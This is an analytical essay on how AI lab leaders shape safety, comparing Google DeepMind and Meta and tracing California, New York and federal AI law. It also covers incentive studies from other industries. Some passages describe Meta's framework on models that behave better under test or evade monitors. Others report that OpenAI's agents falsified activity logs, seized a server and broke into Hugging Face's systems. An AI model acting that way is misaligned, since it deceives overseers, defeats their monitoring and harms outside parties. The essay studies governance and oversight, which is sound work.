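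Hassabis's position has been fairly consistent. He refused to sign the 2023 letter that Musk signed, arguing that a six-month pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, took part. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if its tests found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

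A promise to pause only if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others pause. The Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause alone. Hassabis therefore became more explicit in his support for a collective pause while his own company's commitment weakened.

In its July 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body at Google that could halt a release over the objections of senior executives. It recommended that Google appoint an executive risk officer and bring in independent auditors. Pichai and Alphabet's board can presumably stop any release, but neither is a check on a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

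Hassabis now has less authority. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. Hassabis will advise him.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, Hassabis had less control over the decisions of 2025 and early 2026 than his title suggested, and he deserves less credit and blame for them.

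Google's biggest delay of the year was to its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which missed three release dates that summer. The engineers blamed the company's neglect of coding abilities, so this delay doesn't count as caution either.

### What Meta allowed its chatbots to do

Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes, so he can't claim to lack authority. He has used that authority to build AI into products that billions of people already use.

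In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which contained guidelines for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual", to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to state false medical information. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

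Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies. That is hard to accept, because several departments had reviewed and approved the rules, although senior people may not have read every passage of such a long document closely.

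Two people who had worked on Meta's AI products told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously, and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment. The anonymous account suggests that his staff thought he would reward faster launches and fewer restrictions, but it doesn't show that he knew about the rules on children. Musk had reportedly shown similar impatience with restrictions on Grok's image generator.

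### The settlement over children's safety

The best evidence of how Meta handled harm under Zuckerberg comes from social media, where it has a much longer record than in AI. State attorneys general accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. A trial began on 18 August 2026, and India Currents reported that Zuckerberg was expected to testify, but Meta settled eight days after the trial began.

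Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Spread over ten years, the combined $18 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. New Mexico had already taken Meta to trial and won about $942 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). Meta denied wrongdoing in the multistate case, according to Scientific American.

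The terms of Meta's settlement may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance and may take concerns directly to the states. The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

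Meta tied some of its concessions to what its competitors do. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. About 30% of the settlement money is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures and make similar payments, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Companies attach much the same condition to pausing AI, but here state governments forced Meta to move before its competitors.

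Meta accepted court-enforced limits only after the states had taken it to trial, although Zuckerberg could have imposed them all himself years earlier. The case provides little evidence about whether Meta's AI could help somebody build a weapon. Google isn't a clean comparison, because it owns YouTube and also faces lawsuits, including claims that its chatbot encouraged people to harm themselves.

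### Whether staff can speak out

Meta's written policy for whistleblowers is reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known case, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta used an agreement she had signed when she left to obtain an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting the book. The order didn't concern AI safety, but Meta's AI staff could see what had happened to her.

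Google's employees have criticised their company much more openly than Meta's have. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch wrote publicly, while working as a researcher at DeepMind, that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a British conciliation service. None of this changed the contract, but it gave outsiders information about Google that they would struggle to get about Meta.

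### Meta's newer safety framework

Meta published its first safety framework for advanced AI in February 2025, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 it replaced this with a fuller version, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework also covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system.

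Meta's approach to loss of control is more concrete than most. It is hard to list every way a runaway system might cause a disaster, so Meta asks whether people could lose either of two abilities they would need to prevent one. The first is judging a model before release, which might fail if the model can detect tests and behaves better during them. The second is monitoring a model in use, which might fail if the model learns to disable or evade its monitors.

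Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff usually test a model without its safeguards and place it in one of three categories. A "moderate" model can go on sale. A "high" model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, so Meta must add safeguards and show that they reduce the risk to moderate. A "critical" model is dangerous even to keep developing, or poses risks that no safeguard can contain in its planned use.

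Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the system in use. Without safeguards, the model reached the "high" category, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of safeguards, concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model in July. The test results changed what Meta did, or at least what it had to document, but Meta alone judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

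The framework also commits Meta to publishing a report with each major model and disclosing in it any sign that training had made the model's reasoning harder to follow. Meta will regularly assess the danger from models that only its own staff use, and is developing a channel for employees to report safety violations anonymously.

The new text is weaker in one important respect. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached the critical level if it could not reduce the danger. The corresponding measure is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta can continue as long as it considers the catastrophic risks acceptable. It also only has to protect a critical model's weights as far as is "commercially practicable".

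Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has the power to approve releases and is also in charge of building the models. A director of alignment and risk supports him. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Zuckerberg controls who is elected to it. As at Google, nobody independent of the executives who want a model released can block the release, though Meta's lines of responsibility are clearer.

### Why Meta improved

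Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking between winter 2025 and July 2026, but this overstates its improvement. Its overall grade rose only one step, from D to D+, while three other companies that had also had a D fell.

Law is the easiest cause to find in the documents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Meta's framework covers the last three requirements and describes the dangers employees may report in words very close to the statute's. The Future of Life Institute also noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

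But the same law applied to xAI, which also had a founder with nearly complete control, and xAI's overall grade fell to an F. The law can explain why Meta wrote a framework, but not why Meta did more with its framework than xAI did.

New staff are probably part of the answer. Meta's technology chief called the company's previous main model, Llama 4, a "disappointment", and in 2025 Zuckerberg hired Wang and rebuilt the company's AI work around a new laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent nine months rebuilding its technology before launching the first Muse Spark in April. The new laboratory's team for testing dangerous abilities wrote the Muse Spark 1.1 report. More capable models also have more dangerous abilities for a company to find.

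The children's settlement can't have caused the improvement, because the states announced it in August and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Meta's lawyers may have learned the value of documented testing from the lawsuits that led to the settlement, which were years old by then, but nobody has shown a connection.

There is no sign that Zuckerberg's priorities changed. He reorganised the laboratory because its models were falling behind, and the people he hired to catch up brought better testing. His control of the company helped because he could spend the money without anyone's permission. Most plausibly, the law set a minimum and the new staff went somewhat beyond it. If so, a commercial founder can improve his company's safety practices without becoming more worried about AI.

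### Which laboratory did better

The institute's reviewers graded six areas of safety, using evidence up to early June 2026, when Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D- |
| Safety framework | C | C- |
| Plans for threats to human survival | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ |
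| Sharing information | B- | D+ |

Google DeepMind did better than Meta in every area. The gap was widest in information sharing and narrowest in safety frameworks and governance. Those last two gaps are understandably narrow, since Meta had just rewritten its framework and neither company has an independent person who can stop a release.

DeepMind's lead is clearest in work that Hassabis and his colleagues directed, such as research and testing, and much smaller where safety conflicted with Google's wider interests. Google dropped its weapons pledge, published safety results late while trying to catch up with OpenAI, and signed the Pentagon contract. Hassabis, who worried about safety but lacked final control, seems to have produced better science and more openness, but not firmer promises.

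Some of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta may have nothing to do with Hassabis. Google started with many more safety researchers, and Meta's grade for current harms reflects its businesses as well as its AI. When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026, the laboratory kept its parent company, its money and most of its staff, so the change offers a better test of his influence. If the laboratory's testing and openness decline under Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's concern for safety probably contributed to them. If they don't, more of the credit belongs to the institution he built, or to the laws that now require much of the same work from Meta.

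## How leaders treat the laws that would bind them

The law now requires frontier developers to do some of the safety work that their leaders could once skip. Those leaders also influenced how strict the laws became by lobbying governors, requesting amendments and funding election campaigns. A leader who says competition keeps his company from being careful alone has a good reason to support such a law, because it binds competitors too. Leaders had two chances to support one in California, a strict bill in 2024 and a milder one in 2025.

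### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a detailed safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked the company every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance.

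If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

Dario Amodei first asked for changes to the bill and got many of them. Legislators removed a proposed state division that would have issued guidance on safety plans, and narrowed the state's power to act against a company before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter signed by Amodei, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic never explicitly supported or opposed the final version.

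Amodei, who is known for fearing AI, helped soften a bill meant to control it. He argued that safety methods were changing too fast for rigid rules, and that clumsy rules could discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. A company that only wanted to avoid liability might make the same argument. But he also praised a part of the bill that could have cost Anthropic a lot of money. It made developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, with their liability depending on the quality of their safety plans.

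OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that weapons risks were a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). These concerns are reasonable, but the bills in Congress that OpenAI said it had endorsed would have supported a federal safety institute, research and education. As the company described them, none would have restricted what it could release. Amodei had warned Newsom that Congress probably wouldn't act in time, and more than two years later it still hadn't passed a comparable law.

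Google and Meta also raised objections, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Elon Musk supported the bill, calling it "a tough call" in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) and citing the risk to the public. Yet the following summer, his company xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report. Musk may have been willing to accept limits that applied to everyone but not to adopt them alone, which would be consistent with the race argument. His support for the bill is still weak evidence of how carefully he would run a company without such a law.

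Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on a new law.

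### The milder law of 2025

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses even more on large companies than the bill he had vetoed. The bigger difference is that it requires much less of those companies.

Legislators had weakened the bill further to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The version dated 5 September included these changes. Three days later Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, though it said it would have preferred federal rules. According to KQED, it was the first large AI company to endorse the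 bill.

Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill. A statement from the sponsors' side, published by the California State Senate, described the bill as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The other companies had made similar commitments and would also have given up little, which makes their behaviour more revealing. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee named among the supporters. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August asking California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own requirements. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the law "a positive step", but this was after Newsom had signed it, when Meta's support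 could no longer affect the outcome.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of SB 53. The table compares the two laws with the bill that failed.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer publishes its own assessment | Developer publishes its own assessment |
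| Outside audits | Every year | None required | None required |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What leaders can still decide

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. If it weakens them, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

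The law also gives leaders a reason to promise less, because a company that misses its own numerical limit can face a penalty. That might help explain why xAI dropped its limits in June 2026, though nobody has shown that the law was the reason.

The penalties are small for companies this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A lawsuit or a public finding that a company had misled people about its safety might hurt more, particularly if the company is publicly traded.

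The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the definitions in SB 53 matter. Under the law, an AI system escaping control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had falsified their activity logs, so this clause might apply, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that it doesn't.

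SB 1047 would have covered incidents that increased the risk of critical harm even if nobody was hurt, including serious failures of a company's technical controls. OpenAI might then have had to tell the state about the seized server it found on 5 July, which could have given outsiders a chance to intervene before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems six days later. But reporting would have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising the danger, which they didn't. The bill would also have banned using dangerous models, but with an exception for reasonable testing.

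SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They cover employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks. An engineer in another role who noticed agents using a forbidden message board could be the first person to see the problem, but might have to rely on California's more general protections.

New York has more room to tighten its rules because a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements without another act of the legislature, the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of the business. Neither provision lets the office decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

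The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they are complying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

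Meta still has to obey the Act, so refusing to sign the code mainly means it has to prove compliance another way. Signing isn't strong evidence of a leader's priorities either. OpenAI and Google resisted SB 1047 while they could still stop it, but the Act was already law when they signed the code.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their executives also spent heavily to influence who will write the next laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national standard and opposes many state rules. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own groups supporting state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving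 $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Nearly all of these leaders say they want federal regulation, so their donations match their stated priorities better than those statements do. But Anthropic was also paying to elect people likely to favour rules it found acceptable. Its donation shows that Amodei wanted more regulation than Brockman or Mark Zuckerberg did, though not that he would accept whatever rules a legislature chose.

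The spending doesn't seem to have kept AI out of the campaign. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but by 1 December they had not settled how to approach AI legislation.

### Washington's power over releases

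The Trump administration has resisted state AI laws while gaining considerable power of its own over model releases. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that the agencies considered too burdensome (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June 2026 another order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the framework was not a licensing system.

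On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Lawfare said that this, together with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, amounted to a licensing system in practice.

Unlike SB 53, this power lets the government take a model off the market against its developer's wishes. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without published standards, a leader can't know which precautions would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting on safety grounds. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because a federal court found that the same administration had unlawfully punished it for public criticism earlier in the year.

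A bipartisan federal proposal has been under discussion since June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require licensed, independent auditors to check large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI. The proposal would restore the outside audits that California gave up, but the federal requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

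### The call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis broadly agreed, but Zuckerberg did not. In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies had already gone further than their bosses by signing an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

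Amodei's proposal became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Letting evaluators in doesn't slow developers down, but he also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

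Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He made the November proposal a little over two years later, so it wasn't a sudden change of position. If Congress adopted it, the government could stop Anthropic's own training. Anthropic's safety policy no longer requires the company to stop training when a less careful competitor is close behind.

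David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that a company was using regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Safety rules can have this effect because a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and auditors over billions of dollars of revenue, while a new one can't. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that the laboratories under review must not write the rules.

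The history of SB 1047 is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that such laws mainly protect large developers from small ones. If the bill had done that, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had more reason to welcome it. It also applied only to very expensive models, and SB 53 gives smaller companies lighter duties. The effect of a waiting period is less clear. If every American developer had to wait at the same point, the leader would stay ahead of its domestic rivals, but a foreign developer outside the law would gain two or three months.

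It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that legislators shouldn't let Amodei decide what counts as reasonable regulation. Anthropic has repeatedly supported rules close to what it already does and asked legislators to soften ones that went further. Sacks can make this charge without showing that Amodei wants to destroy smaller companies.

### What a leader could do without a law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that any leader could take alone. A company would name the people who can stop a training run, a release or an agent already at work. For each major decision, it would record who made it, who challenged it beforehand and what happened. It would publish how long it took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team needed to check it. It would also say in advance which checks it had to finish before moving on.

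By their demanding standard, a useful answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has ever stopped anything, the company should admit it. Such answers would be informative about most frontier developers. At OpenAI, for example, they could show which models the safety committee has delayed.

The proposal is designed to be easy to adopt, because it asks a company to reveal how it makes decisions but not to slow down. Musk could order it at xAI tomorrow, and Zuckerberg at Meta. If they didn't, they would struggle to blame competition. Disclosing the measure of building time might be harder for companies than the paper acknowledges, though, since Anthropic has already kept details about the speed of its research out of METR's published assessment.

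The next step would be a contract giving an independent supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as a very large training run. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can order it to change course. The evaluators Amodei and Altman have promised can only inspect and warn. As of October, the paper found no laboratory that had said which outsiders could stop its actions. Governments can, as Anthropic learned in June.

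A contract would still be weakest when a company most wanted to escape it, because the company could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The authors therefore conclude that lasting oversight needs a law. Three of the four authors develop tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the idea. That doesn't undermine their point about contracts, and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause supports it.

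### Whether strong law would make leaders matter less

Suppose a careful leader would choose precautions that score 8 out of 10, and a careless one would choose precautions that score 2. A legal minimum of 1 would leave this six-point gap unchanged, a minimum of 5 would halve it, and a minimum of 8 would close it. SB 53 sets a fairly low minimum for controlling risks, because companies choose their own limits, but it is stricter about publishing information. Leaders' priorities should therefore affect how safe their models are more than they affect whether the company publishes a framework.

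Even a much stronger law would depend on people inside the company, because regulators can't respond to a warning that nobody reports. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand what their own staff had seen in May. A law can protect employees from punishment for raising warnings, but it can't easily make their managers listen. A careful leader can encourage employees to speak up and give them time to investigate.

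Compulsory insurance might influence some decisions that inspectors would miss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could make AI developers more careful by inspecting them, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout thinks the benefits could outweigh this in frontier AI because developers face intense competition, have overconfident founders and might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Insurance would then give a careless leader a financial reason to take precautions.

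Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't expect this to happen without government intervention. The article proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer covering several major developers and a ban on companies insuring themselves through subsidiaries. But the insurer would have to price disasters that have never happened, and Anthropic has warned investors that the damages could be too large to insure. Legislators would also have to pass the requirement over the objections of any companies that didn't want to pay for it.

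## Leaders, incentives and injuries in aviation, health care and manufacturing

In older industries, researchers have used recalls, injuries and deaths to study whether safety depends on who owns a company, how it pays its chief executive and what its leader did before taking the job. Almost none of these studies measure whether the leader cared about safety, so they are better evidence about commercial pressure and corporate control than about leaders' stated priorities.

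### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose a chief executive holds options on 100,000 shares at $50 each. If the share price rises to $80, the options are worth $3 million. If it falls to $20, the options are worth nothing, but the executive hasn't lost any money. Someone who had bought 100,000 shares at $50 would have lost $3 million. Boards grant options because they think executives are naturally too cautious.

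*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) compares the share of 386 chief executives' pay that came from stock options over two years with their companies' product recalls in the following year. The data cover 2004 to 2011 and come from listed companies that make food, drink, personal care products, drugs and medical devices. The study counts only recalls of products that could harm people, whether temporarily or fatally. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them.

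Adam Wowak said in a university announcement, Gilroy's *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015), that the link between stock options and recalls was weaker for long-serving chief executives and that founders were "more or less immune" to it. He suggested that founders care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. In the New York Times, Morgenson's *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (2015) reported that founders' companies had fewer recalls. That is a different claim, because a founder's company could have many recalls even if stock options didn't add to them. Elon Musk's record at xAI shows that founders can be careless for reasons unrelated to how a board pays them.

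The study can't show that stock options cause recalls. A board that wants a bolder company may both hire a bolder executive and pay in options. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure, since a careful company may withdraw a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The study didn't cover ordinary or restricted shares, which lose value when a gamble fails and make up most of the AI founders' wealth.

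### Earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses one even slightly. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent a share.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that a company that exactly meets its earnings forecast, or beats it by no more than two cents, has probably strained to do so. They examined more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, compared with 3.69 in companies that missed or comfortably beat them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing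 the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the difference was between 5% and 15% after the researchers controlled for other factors.

Injuries rose where these companies got more output from each employee and where they cut discretionary spending. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so it is an inference that the cuts included training and supervision.

The link was weaker where people other than the chief executive had made injuries expensive for the company. This was the case in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and in companies that depended on government contracts, which can be hard to win with a poor safety record.

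The injury records come from employers, which is a weakness. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator that collected them, warns in *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* that it doesn't believe the figures for the workplaces with the highest rates. The US Government Accountability Office later found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) that employers had filed no injury summaries for more than half of the workplaces it thought should have reported. If companies straining to meet a forecast also hide injuries, the real effect is larger than Caskey and Ozel found.

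Investors' attention isn't always harmful, though. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and were more likely to write safety into the chief executive's contract. Perhaps close scrutiny improves safety even though being a cent short of a target harms it, but the two findings are not easy to reconcile, since the same analysts set the target.

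Attention from headquarters may also improve safety or worsen it, depending on the financial pressure the company is under. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations than others, but had more when the company was under pressure to meet a forecast.

### Buyouts that helped workers and harmed patients

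Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years, which could give them a reason to cut corners on safety. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell in American workplaces after buyouts, while Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that more patients died in nursing homes after buyouts.

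| | Cohn and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 395 workplaces of 114 listed companies, bought between 1997 and 2007 | 1,674 nursing homes, bought in 128 deals, and 4.2 million patients across all for-profit homes |
| Comparison | Up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry, without a buyout | Other for-profit homes over the same years |
| Effect | Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% | Deaths within 90 days of discharge rose by 11% |
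| Main weakness | Buyers chose which companies to buy | Buyers chose which homes to buy |

At the average workplace, which had 448 people, the improvement meant three or four fewer injuries a year. It appeared in the second year after the buyout, about when new routines would start to work. Injury figures might have fallen only because fewer injuries were reported, so the researchers also checked unannounced OSHA inspections. Inspectors became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation.

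*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, a Dutch study of 56,000 people, found no sign that buyouts damaged employees' health, but people in poorer health were more likely to lose their jobs. A workforce can look safer because its most vulnerable members have left, though that wouldn't explain the American inspection results.

After a private equity buyout, nursing homes took in patients who were less ill, so a simple comparison showed deaths rising by only 2%. Gupta and colleagues instead compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity, since most people go to a home nearby. Patients who lived closer to one were about as ill as other patients but more likely to end up there. This comparison gave the 11% increase in deaths, or about two more for every 100 patients. The researchers estimated that this came to some 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

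The best explanation for the difference is who pays when safety gets worse. A factory owner pays for an injury through lost working time, insurance, fines and lawsuits, and perhaps a lower price when selling the company. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to later list on the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for private equity firms to sell.

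A nursing home owner can avoid most of these costs. The government provides about 75% of a typical home's revenue, at a daily rate that doesn't depend on the quality of care, and patients respond little or not at all to published ratings. After buyouts, the homes' ratings fell, yet admissions rose by 3.3%. The new owners cut hours by about 3% for the assistants and practical nurses who do most of the daily care, but increased them by about 10% for registered nurses, whose numbers regulators check.

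Buyouts can benefit customers as well as workers. Both papers cite Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants got better health ratings after buyouts. But inspectors grade restaurant kitchens, and diners can easily eat somewhere else.

Injuries fell after buyouts of companies that had been on the stock market, but not in a smaller sample of companies that were already private. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that buyers sometimes planned for earnings to drop for two years while they invested, an option listed companies don't have. This fits Caskey and Ozel's findings, though listed and private companies differ in many other ways. Debt seems to be bad for safety in both settings. Injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt, and care got worse mainly in nursing homes that already had large liabilities.

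New leaders don't explain why workplaces became safer. Injuries fell no further at companies where the buyer replaced the chair of the board, and if anything they fell less where it replaced the chief executive. Companies that change their chief executive may already be in worse trouble, but many of the others became safer under the leader they already had. Their owner had changed, and managers described much closer monitoring of daily operations.

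### Doctors in charge of hospitals

Leaders also differ in what they know. Amanda Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011) compared hospitals whose chief executives were doctors with those run by professional managers, using the US News & World Report rankings of the top 100 American hospitals in cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care. The hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher.

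Goodall had a single year of data and couldn't rule out that excellent hospitals find it easier to attract eminent doctors as leaders. The rankings also rely partly on a hospital's reputation among doctors, who may think well of a hospital because a doctor runs it.

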